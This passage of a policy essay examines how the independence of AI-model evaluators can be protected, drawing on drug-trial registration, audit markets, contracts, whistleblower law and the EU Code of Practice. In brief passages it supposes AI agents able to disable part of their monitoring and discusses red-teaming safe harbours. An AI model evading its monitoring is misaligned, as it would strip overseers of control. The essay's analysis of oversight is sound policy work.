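In September 2001 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose guidelines leading medical journals follow, tried to limit sponsors' control by using its members' power to reject papers. It recommends that researchers avoid agreements that interfere with their access to the full data or their ability to analyse, interpret and submit the results.

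Duke University researchers checked contracts at 108 institutions between November 2001 and January 2002 and found that the guidelines had "largely been ignored", according to California Healthline's *Most Research Contracts Fail To Follow Conflict-of-Interest Guidelines, NEJM Study Finds* (2002). At the typical institution, only 1% of agreements for multi-hospital trials required that a report's authors have independent access to all the trial data, Duke Health reported. The researchers began checking only two months after the guidelines came out, so institutions had had little time to adopt them. But the Danish trials approved more than a decade later were hardly better. Of the 32 that industry fully sponsored, 29 had explicit constraints on publication.

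The editors could refuse a paper, but they rarely saw the contract. A later study in The BMJ of 200 industry-funded trials from leading journals found that articles often did not identify who had done the statistical analysis. Of 600 highly cited trials published after 2018, 47% involved industry analysts, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*.

### Registration

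A public register lists a trial before anyone knows its result. If no article follows, outsiders can ask why, and if an article reports a different main outcome from the one in the register, they can see the change. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 but filled slowly. In 2004 the journal editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) reports that registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. Some journals still accepted unregistered trials.

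The 2022 paper repeats the antidepressant study for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. Among trials that the FDA did not judge positive, the share with an article that honestly reported the result rose from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for the newer ones. (The 11% is 4 of 37 trials; the 2008 paper counted 3 of 36.) Articles exaggerated the newer drugs' effect half as much as they had the older drugs'. All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs had accurate articles.

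The paper lists 30 trials, eight of them without a registry number. Six of those eight never appeared in a journal. All 22 trials with a number did, although two unfavourable ones appeared only in a pooled article that presented them as a success. Registration may have made trials hard to leave unpublished, but the unregistered ones were probably also the older ones, and five of the six unpublished trials concerned a single drug, vilazodone. Turner and colleagues think the new policies played a major role, but they allow that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement without those policies.

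### Mandatory reporting

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal publishes them. The usual deadline is one year after the trial ends. The law covers only a "narrow subgroup" of trials, according to FDAAA TrialsTracker's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker*.

Compliance was low at first. IntuitionLabs (2026), a commercial source, cites a study in which 13.4% of trials from 2008 to 2012 reported results within a year and 38.3% had reported them by September 2013. The latest official figures are better but still poor. Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) reports that nearly 30% of the trials the FDA considers "highly likely" to fall under the law have no results on the site. On 30 March 2026 the agency sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than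 3,000 trials. The FDA (2026) acknowledged that some recipients may have submitted results that had not yet passed a quality check.

The FDA can fine those who report trial results late up to $10,000 a day, but it has not fined anyone in the last five years, according to RAPS, a professional society for people in medical regulation. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines (UAEM) petitioned the agency to impose fines, it agreed to publish its warning notices but refused the other requests, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. UAEM then pressed 39 sponsors with poor records to catch up. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, though it fell at some, according to UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026).

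Almost a third of the relevant trials still lack reported results, even though the law requires them and provides for serious penalties. Registration seems to have achieved more for the effort involved, perhaps because the journals' threat was credible. A researcher who failed to register might lose the chance of a prestigious publication, while a company that ignored the FDA's deadline would probably receive only a letter.

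### How far the comparison with AI holds

The contractual lessons from drug trials apply almost unchanged to AI evaluation. A sponsor can use a confidentiality clause to veto publication, or present obstruction as scientific criticism, and readers cannot rely on a general claim of independence. The remedies are harder to copy because they relied on institutions that AI evaluation lacks.

No regulator holds the full results of AI evaluations the way the FDA holds those of drug trials, so nobody could repeat Turner's study for AI. No ethics committee keeps the protocols of AI evaluations on file either. Paludan-Müller and colleagues obtained the drug-trial protocols they studied through freedom-of-information requests, although they had to sign confidentiality agreements. The terms of AI evaluations are public only when one of the parties chooses to disclose them, and the parties with the worst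 terms are the least likely to do so.

Developers also publish their own system cards, so there is no editor who can refuse an evaluation with a bad contract. The evaluators might take on this role. Rennie worried that research money would go to the most compliant universities, and he wanted their national associations to agree on standard contract terms. That was difficult with hundreds of medical centres competing for trials. A dozen AI evaluators could more easily agree to list every assessment publicly before it starts, with its questions and the date when a report is due, and to turn down work that a developer wants to keep off the list. The agreement would fail if developers could hire a firm that had not joined. Independent reviewers can also be hard to find in a small field. Rennie had trouble finding thyroid experts without financial ties to the company to review Dong's paper.

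In a large drug trial, a doctor usually sees only the patients at one hospital, and only the sponsor has the complete data. An AI evaluator that designs and runs its own tests has all the results, so it can tell when a summary misrepresents them. This advantage shrinks when the developer selects which records the evaluator sees, as OpenAI did at first in the Hugging Face investigation.

Levothyroxine was the same drug in 1997 as in 1990, so Dong's result was still useful after six years. A developer may replace its model within months, so a long delay is nearly as effective as a ban on publication. Even the one-year deadline in American trial law would be far too slow. Independent researchers could also have bought Synthroid and repeated the study with other funding. They cannot do that with a model that a company uses only internally, so if the company suppresses a finding about such a model,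 there may never be another study to replace it.

Unlike a finding that a cheap pill works as well as an expensive one, an AI evaluator's findings may show how to defeat a safeguard. A rule requiring publication of full results within a fixed period could therefore do harm. Registration avoids most of this problem, because an entry recording that an evaluator has begun to test a model's monitoring reveals very little to an attacker. A brief statement of whether the result was favourable would usually be safe as well.

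Developers will still sometimes claim danger where there is none. The president of the company that blocked Dong's paper told the Wall Street Journal, "I stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk." Doctors could eventually read the study and judge that claim. When the evidence really is too dangerous to publish, a neutral reviewer has to judge the claim instead.

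## Payment, choice of evaluator and fear of losing access

An evaluator with full editorial control may still suppress its own findings, by choosing a milder word or leaving out a doubtful result to stay on good terms with the developer. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted making some judgement calls with future invitations in mind. Such softening misleads readers as much as editing by the developer would. Readers cannot see it as they can a marked redaction, and the evaluator may not notice it either.

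### Fees and free computing

An evaluator that depends on fees has a reason to please whoever pays them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor might ask itself "Is my business going to dry up?" before publishing an unfavourable report.

METR does not charge AI companies for its work, but it uses their products without paying for all the computing power and needs their permission to study unreleased models. NPR reports that METR has disclosed that both give it an incentive to maintain "a cordial relationship with AI companies".

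METR could give up the free computing fairly easily. In August it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, though the new commitments may cover several years. Its team used about $400,000 worth of credits at OpenAI, or 0.6% of the $71 million. But METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which no donor can buy. An evaluator funded by donations should also name its large donors, since some may own shares in AI companies.

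Working unpaid does not guarantee an evaluator control of the text either. Tom's Guide reports that METR was not paid to assess Claude Opus 5.5, but that Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final version.

### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was important and urgent, but that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Accenture may also work with other developers.

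Anthropic and Accenture were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with an Accenture practice built around Claude. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would get access to Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Accenture therefore earns money by helping companies adopt the models that Faculty evaluates. A report of a serious flaw in Claude could cost Accenture business even if Anthropic accepted the criticism.

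Both companies present Accenture's commercial experience as an advantage. Anthropic says that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will inform the evaluations. Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, says in its press release that safety requires "a clear understanding of how AI is used in the real world" as well as technical expertise. NPR reported that neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its announcement. When NPR asked about it, Accenture pointed to the press releases and Anthropic did not respond.

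Accenture's size gives it some protection from financial pressure. Its annual revenue is about $70 billion, so even if Anthropic spent its entire $1 billion on Accenture's services, the fees would average only 0.3% of that. Accenture also announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before its Anthropic one, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it would have a conflict of interest at OpenAI too. Faculty's managers may also care a great deal about fees that are trivial to Accenture, its parent company.

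According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, Anthropic has since set out criteria under which evaluators should not own shares in the developer or receive funding from it. Anthropic's direct payments to Accenture are hard to reconcile with the funding criterion. Faculty's work was still at an early stage in October, and Faculty had less access and weaker publication rights than METR.

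Financial auditing offers a partial solution. Since 2002, American law has barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues by the same logic that AI evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. But Accenture's Claude practice serves other businesses, so this rule might not cover it. The AI Evaluator Forum's ban on any other significant commercial business would cover it, and Accenture would have to choose between the two lines of work. If it chose the more lucrative one, the field would lose a firm that can expand quickly. A milder rule would separate Faculty's evaluators from Accenture's Claude practice and forbid tying their pay to its sales.

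### Acquisition offers, jobs and friendships

According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four evaluators it chose in November, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire apparently thought it could be more valuable on its own. The refusal suggests that its owners are not eager to sell to OpenAI, though they might accept a higher offer later. Goodfire's assessment is also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

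Other evaluators with outside investors may face similar pressure. Vals AI, a for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will presumably want a return, and an AI developer is a plausible buyer for the company. A contract could require an evaluator to disclose any acquisition talks with the developer and forbid new talks until a year after the report.

The prospect of a job at a developer can influence an evaluator's staff even without an offer, because developers employ many people to do related work for high pay. Bak-Coleman's criticism that the Forum's AEF-1 standard misses pending job offers is therefore important, even though such offers are probably rarer than vague hopes of one.

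METR also discloses personal ties. It works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. NPR reports that METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs potential bias against the skills a project needs. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

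Share ownership is easier to regulate than personal relationships. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude anyone from an evaluation if they or an immediate family member directly own equity in the company. The evaluator could reassign anyone who has a partner or close friend on the team being assessed, and disclose less close ties without naming the people involved.

### The next invitation

An evaluator with no financial or personal ties to a developer still needs that developer to grant it access. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* notes experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. A developer that disliked a report could let the evaluator's agreement expire and claim to want a fresh perspective.

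METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that criticism does not always end a relationship. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). METR also recommended that readers refer to its original review, so Anthropic could not remove the criticism by revising the report. Five months later, Anthropic gave six METR employees the deepest access it has announced for any evaluator.

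This is only one case, and METR is the best-known evaluator in the field. Dropping METR after a critical review would have attracted attention, but few people would notice if a developer stopped inviting a small firm.

SecureBio is in a weaker position. It is reviewing a chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval before it can publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review, so it will already know what SecureBio found when it decides. There is no sign that this has influenced SecureBio, but it creates a conflict of interest. Anthropic could avoid this by publishing its conditions for better terms in advance and limiting them to matters such as security and technical competence.

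### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, about a week before they published an open letter on 8 October. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

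Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigators. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him because of "the way I communicated with METR", but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job", and that he believed the real reason was his repeated warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denied leaking any. Wang said the dismissals signalled to remaining staff that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups.

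OpenAI said an investigation found that all three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that the breach went beyond what the researchers' letter described. They denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and said they generally keep employment matters private. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

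Both sides could be sincere, since an employee could believe that a disclosure was part of his job while his employer believed that it broke the rules. OpenAI's statement doesn't identify the information or explain how the researchers allegedly mishandled it. Privacy is a normal reason for an employer to withhold such details, but without them the public cannot tell who is right.

The dismissals could discourage staff from talking to evaluators even if they were justified. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that OpenAI would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. OpenAI disputed his characterisation and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

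The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not cut METR off, and its November agreements included one with METR, although OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers criticised the terms of the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

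A clearer rule would protect both sides. The developer could tell staff in writing what they may discuss with evaluators, name someone who can answer questions quickly, and promise not to punish anyone for a good-faith conversation within those limits. It could still dismiss an employee who copied secret files for someone outside the agreement. If it removed an evaluator's main contact during an assessment, it would have to provide a replacement immediately, and the evaluator could report the change.

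### What happens when companies choose their auditors

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. If one agency refused to give the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies had government approval, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, so licensing AI evaluators would not be enough if developers could still shop among them.

The choice of evaluator can distort the evidence even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose half the evaluators are thorough and catch 80% of flawed models, while the other half catch only 40%. As in the earlier invented example, 20% of models are flawed, evaluators wrongly criticise 10% of sound ones, and readers cannot tell the two kinds of evaluator apart.

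| How the developer gets its evaluator | Share of assessments by less thorough evaluators | Chance of a flaw after a favourable report |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 50% | 10.0% |
| Keeps one until it reports unfavourably, then draws another at random | 60% in the long run | 10.9% |
| Chooses a less thorough one from the start | 100% | 14.3% |

Dropping critical evaluators has a modest effect here because thorough evaluators also write many favourable reports. Choosing a less thorough evaluator from the start does more harm. Protecting evaluators from dismissal would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved if developers still chose their evaluators.

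The best evidence from a real audit market comes from the industrial Indian state of Gujarat. The state required heavily polluting plants to have an annual environmental audit, but the plants chose and paid the auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

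They randomly selected about half of the plants for the new system and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, plants received randomly assigned auditors, who earned a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

Under the old system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (fine dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable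 report.

The experiment is strong evidence that auditors' incentives affect what they report. But Duflo and her colleagues combined random assignment with central payment, repeat measurements and rewards for accuracy, so the experiment does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. The plants were also legally required to undergo an audit, whereas an AI developer in a voluntary scheme could withdraw if it disliked its assigned evaluator.

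Checking an AI evaluator's accuracy is harder than measuring smoke again. A second evaluator could repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, but this would not catch a dangerous behaviour that neither thought to look for. Kalkar and colleagues suggest including simulated cases in evaluators' routine work without telling them which are simulated. For example, an organiser could plant a known fault in a copy of a monitoring system and see whether the evaluator reports it.

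### What the remedies cost

Some remedies need only a contract or a change in an evaluator's own policy.

| Remedy | Main cost | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for completed work, whatever the findings | Very little | Hope of another contract |
| Disclosure of payments, credits and ties | Some loss of staff privacy | The conflicts themselves |
| Excluding staff with shares or close relationships | Loss of scarce experts | Loyalty to the wider professional circle |
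| Rotation between evaluators | Each new team has to learn the systems | Hope of returning, or of work at another developer |
| Cooling-off period before jobs at the developer | Harder recruitment | Hope of a job later |

Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators at agreed stages, such as when they deliver their evidence. Evaluators would get no bonus for a favourable result. They would also get none for finding more failures, because such a bonus could encourage them to exaggerate trivial ones. The bonuses in Gujarat avoided both problems by rewarding accuracy, but they required a reliable way to measure it.

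A pooled fund would end direct payments from a developer to its evaluator. If each of the six developers that signed the White House Accord needed $5 million of evaluation a year, the fund would need $30 million a year. The $5 million figure is in line with Brundage and colleagues' estimate of several million for a high-assurance audit. The $1 billion that Anthropic expects to invest over five years averages $200 million a year, more than six times what the fund would need. The total cost is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than getting every developer to pay and agreeing on who controls the fund.

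Voluntary contributions would leave the fund vulnerable because companies could stop paying. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust that initially received $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take the money back, but the board depends on the company for more. Kalkar and colleagues would instead have the law require developers to pay in advance. They would also set aside money for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. Public money could further reduce the dependence on industry, but taxpayers would bear the cost, and a government might cut the budget after an unwelcome report.

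**Assignment by a third party.** A developer can pay for an evaluation without choosing who does it. Britain's financial regulator may appoint the expert who reviews a firm and make the firm pay. Kalkar and colleagues propose that an independent administrator assign evaluators to AI companies according to competence, security and conflicts of interest. A company could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

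Developers would lose some control over who sees their secrets, and the administrator would need enough expertise to match evaluators to technical questions. The field is also small. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed AI evaluators, says it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Far fewer can assess a frontier developer from the inside. If only three candidates were qualified, a random draw would prevent the developer from choosing the most lenient one, but it could not provide an evaluator without professional ties to the industry.

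Developers could try having evaluators assigned to them before any law requires it. Each developer could vet several evaluators for security in advance and let an outside body draw one for each assessment. The developer might still exclude its toughest critics during vetting, so it would have to publish the list of vetted evaluators and give specific reasons for any exclusion.

A developer could promise an evaluator two years of access and agree to end it early only for a serious breach of security or confidentiality, with a neutral reviewer deciding any dispute. The evaluator could then publish an unfavourable report in the third month without risking the remaining 21 months of access. The promise would have to cover computing power and staff time as well as entry to the building, because the developer could otherwise let the evaluator in but withhold the resources needed to examine anything.

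An evaluator on a renewable term might become more cautious as the term neared its end. A fixed term with no immediate renewal would avoid this, but the developer would lose an evaluator that had learned its systems, and the successor would need time to learn them. To reduce this loss, a second organisation could start six months before the first one left, though both would have to be paid and accommodated during the overlap.

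## Enforcement, escalation and the law

A promise of continued access protects an evaluator only if the evaluator can hold the developer to it. The September promises are hard to enforce because they are not contracts.

### Promises and contracts

Amodei in his essay and Altman in his post promised access to evaluators in general and asked for nothing in return. In American law a contract normally needs an exchange between identifiable parties, so an evaluator that never got access would probably have no claim. Courts sometimes enforce a one-sided promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. An evaluator might succeed on that ground if it hired staff after a developer confirmed a start date in writing, but would struggle if it had only read the essay.

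The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company whose public claims deceive consumers. But the evaluator can't make the agency bring a case, and a company that changes its mind about a commitment hasn't necessarily deceived anyone.

A developer could make its promise firmer by writing it into its published safety framework. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. Developers may amend their frameworks, but they must publish and explain any material change. A developer that means to keep its promise would lose little by including it in the framework.

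A contract gives the evaluator its own rights, but a court can enforce only what the contract makes clear. A promise of "read access to the incident log until 30 June" is much easier to enforce than one of "employee-like access". Readers of the evaluator's report are not parties to the contract, so they generally can't sue if the developer blocks publication.

### Contractual remedies

If a developer locks an evaluator out halfway through an assessment, the evaluator could ask a court for an injunction ordering the developer to restore access. But courts are reluctant to make two organisations keep working together, especially if a judge would have to supervise the details. The developer may also release the model before the hearing.

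An evaluator with a right to publish can do so without an injunction. The developer would have to go to court to stop it, probably claiming that the report contains trade secrets. American courts are reluctant to block speech in advance, but less so when the speaker has signed a confidentiality agreement. The outcome would then depend heavily on whether the publication clause clearly overrides that agreement.

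Damages compensate for financial loss, but an unpaid nonprofit loses little money when a developer blocks its report. Most of the harm falls on people who would have read it. The contract could set the damages in advance, but courts won't enforce a sum that punishes the developer instead of estimating the evaluator's loss. If four evaluators who each cost $300,000 a year spend three months on an assessment, the wasted work is worth $300,000, a small sum for a large developer.

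Arbitration replaces the court with a private decision-maker, who can have technical expertise and may decide within weeks. But the proceedings are often confidential, so a developer could hide the dispute as well as the report. The contract should let the evaluator disclose the dispute and its outcome.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a permanent arbitration authority whose decisions on access would bind both sides. A company that objected to a request would have to offer an alternative, and the authority would decide whether it was good enough. If the company still didn't provide what was needed, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. This would stop a company from getting a favourable report by withholding evidence. A panel of other evaluators would review disputes about the findings themselves.

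Publication by default is the remedy that best suits a small evaluator. The contract allows publication once a deadline passes or the developer breaks the agreement, so the developer has to sue to stop it. For example, if the developer ended access early without good cause, the evaluator could wait ten business days and then publish what it had found, removing only security-sensitive details. This works only if the evaluator still has its notes.

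The other remedies may be too expensive. A $2 million lawsuit would take 15% of the contributions METR received in 2024, and a smaller evaluator might not have the money. Even the winner of an American lawsuit normally pays its own lawyers, unless a contract or statute requires the loser to pay them. The developer's lawyers could also demand the evaluator's internal messages, and other developers might hesitate to invite an organisation that had sued one of them. The mere prospect of a lawsuit can be enough to stop publication, as happened with Betty Dong's thyroid study. An evaluator could reduce this risk through a contract that requires the developer to pay both sides' legal costs if the evaluator wins, or by joining others in a legal defence fund.

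### Safe harbours

An evaluator may also fear that its testing breaks the law. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for researchers who test publicly available models without a contract. Developers' terms of service prohibit many of the attacks such research requires. As far as Longpre and colleagues knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator plagiarised other people's work.

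Two American statutes add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical protections. Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments in response:

- **A legal safe harbour.** The developer treats good-faith research as authorised, promises not to sue under these statutes, and waives any terms of service that forbid the research.
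- **A technical safe harbour.** The developer makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It offers an appeal to anyone it suspends, and restores the accounts of those who acted in good faith.

In return, researchers stay within the agreed scope, protect other people's data and report flaws promptly. They keep the details secret for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The paper's most important condition is that the company can't be the only judge of good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" on this point in their existing safe harbours for security research, so a researcher who had embarrassed either company could hardly rely on its protection.

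A company's safe harbour also can't prevent a criminal prosecution. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but a later administration could change that policy. A safe harbour doesn't bind other companies either. If an embedded evaluator's test of an AI agent went wrong and the agent broke into someone else's server, the server's owner could still sue. Longpre and colleagues propose that the developer state publicly that the researcher acted in good faith. Embedded evaluators should also ask the developer to pay for their legal defence.

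For embedded work, Charnock and colleagues suggest that the contract include the safe harbour and specify which activities it covers and when it ends. Brundage and colleagues want protection to depend on following established good practice, so that it doesn't leave a gap in liability. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, goes further and would give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. That would remove much of the legal pressure on evaluators, but it would seem to protect careless ones too.

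### Lawsuits by other people

Someone harmed by a model could sue the developer and demand the evaluator's notes as evidence. A confidentiality agreement generally doesn't override such a demand. Developers therefore have a reason to withhold board minutes and incident reports from evaluators, since the evaluator may be forced to disclose them. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator tell the developer about any legal demand, where the law allows, and seek a court order to protect sensitive material.

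The risk to the developer also protects the public, because a lawsuit could reveal a finding that the developer had blocked. A contract that requires evaluators to delete their notes when they leave could destroy evidence of that finding, so it should suspend deletion if either side expects a lawsuit.

### Whistleblower protection

Whistleblower laws mainly protect employees. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says Illinois's new law, SB 315, protects "employees who raise AI safety concerns". SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A METR researcher with a desk at Anthropic is still METR's employee, so neither law clearly stops Anthropic from ending the researcher's access after a report to the authorities. New York's general whistleblower law also covers some independent contractors, but an evaluator's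 salaried staff probably don't count as the developer's contractors.

The EU's wording is broader. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) refers to not retaliating against "any person" who gives the authorities information acquired through work performed for the developer. This could include a paid evaluator, but a developer might argue that an unpaid one worked for the public instead. The passage is also one item in a list joined by "and/or", so a developer may be able to follow the Code without adopting that item.

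Federal trade-secret law protects any individual, including an outside evaluator, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. But it may not cover reports about practices that are dangerous but legal, and it doesn't stop a developer from ending an evaluator's access. Charnock and colleagues therefore want contracts to allow whistleblowing as an exception to confidentiality and to forbid retaliation. They also want to protect individual evaluators from their own organisation, which may want to stay on good terms with the developer.

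### Where to take a serious finding

METR's public report on its pilot at Anthropic does not describe any formal procedure METR could have used if the company had refused to fix the gaps David Rein found. Charnock and colleagues propose escalating serious findings in steps.

The evaluator first reports to a senior employee responsible for safety, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. This person knows the systems and can often order a fix immediately. But they may have reason to play down a finding that reflects badly on their own work, and may lack the authority to delay a profitable release.

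If the company's response is inadequate, the evaluator goes to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Such a body can help only if it is independent of management and can compel action. Its members may also need technical help to judge whether management or the evaluator is right. An evaluator who has left the site may not learn until the next assessment that the company ignored a finding, so the contract should require the company to reply in writing.

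The last step is to escalate to a government body, which may be able to investigate or order changes. Charnock and colleagues would reserve this step for exceptional cases, such as possible violations of the law or imminent threats to safety. They doubt that developers will readily accept it while assessments are voluntary. Governments may also have no power to act on a finding that reveals no violation. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A serious weakness in monitoring might not meet that threshold until an incident was already under way.

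Each escalation step needs a deadline. Suppose an evaluator finds that agents can disable part of their monitoring, and the developer plans a release in 15 business days. If the safety executive and the board each have five business days to respond, the government would hear of the problem five business days before the release. If each has ten, the model will be released before the board's deadline. If the danger is immediate, the evaluator should be able to notify the executive, the board and the government at the same time.

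### The European Code

The EU's Code is a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the AI Act, according to a statement by the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A developer that signs the Code agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its models, in addition to running its own tests, with two exceptions in Appendix 3.5.

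The first exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed or on the market before the Code appeared. The new model must not score materially higher on relevant benchmarks or create materially different risks. The developer decides whether a model qualifies but must justify the decision to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models.

The second exception applies if the developer searches early but fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer may then proceed, but must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of a search. Few organisations can do this work, so a developer could plausibly end up without an evaluator. The exception would be harder to justify if poor terms were the reason nobody applied.

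Under European Commission guidance in the Code on access, evaluators should get adequate computing power and, where appropriate, a model's activations, its chain of thought and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most tests, but does not set this as a minimum. Developers may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission.

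Before releasing a model, the developer sends the AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. The report also includes any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. An unfavourable result should therefore reach the AI Office even if a confidentiality agreement prevents the developer from including the evaluator's own report. The public may see only the developer's summary, with sensitive commercial information removed.

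The Code bans retaliation against evaluators in a separate passage, Measure 3.5, which covers models already on the market. Developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to these models and may not engage in "any legal or technical retaliation" for testing or publication. Evaluators lose this protection if, for example, they intentionally disrupt the service or use their findings to make threats. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which may delay publication by more than 30 business days only in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.

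This is close to a template for a publication clause. But it appears in the passage on released models, so an evaluator embedded before release can't be sure it applies. The parties could copy it into their contract.

### American laws and bills

California and New York mainly require developers to disclose how they manage risk. Illinois's law, SB 315, also requires independent verification (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

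Under SB 315, each large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The auditor must be competent and financially independent, but the developer chooses it. A compliance audit is narrower than an assessment of danger, because a developer could follow a weak framework perfectly and still have unsafe models.

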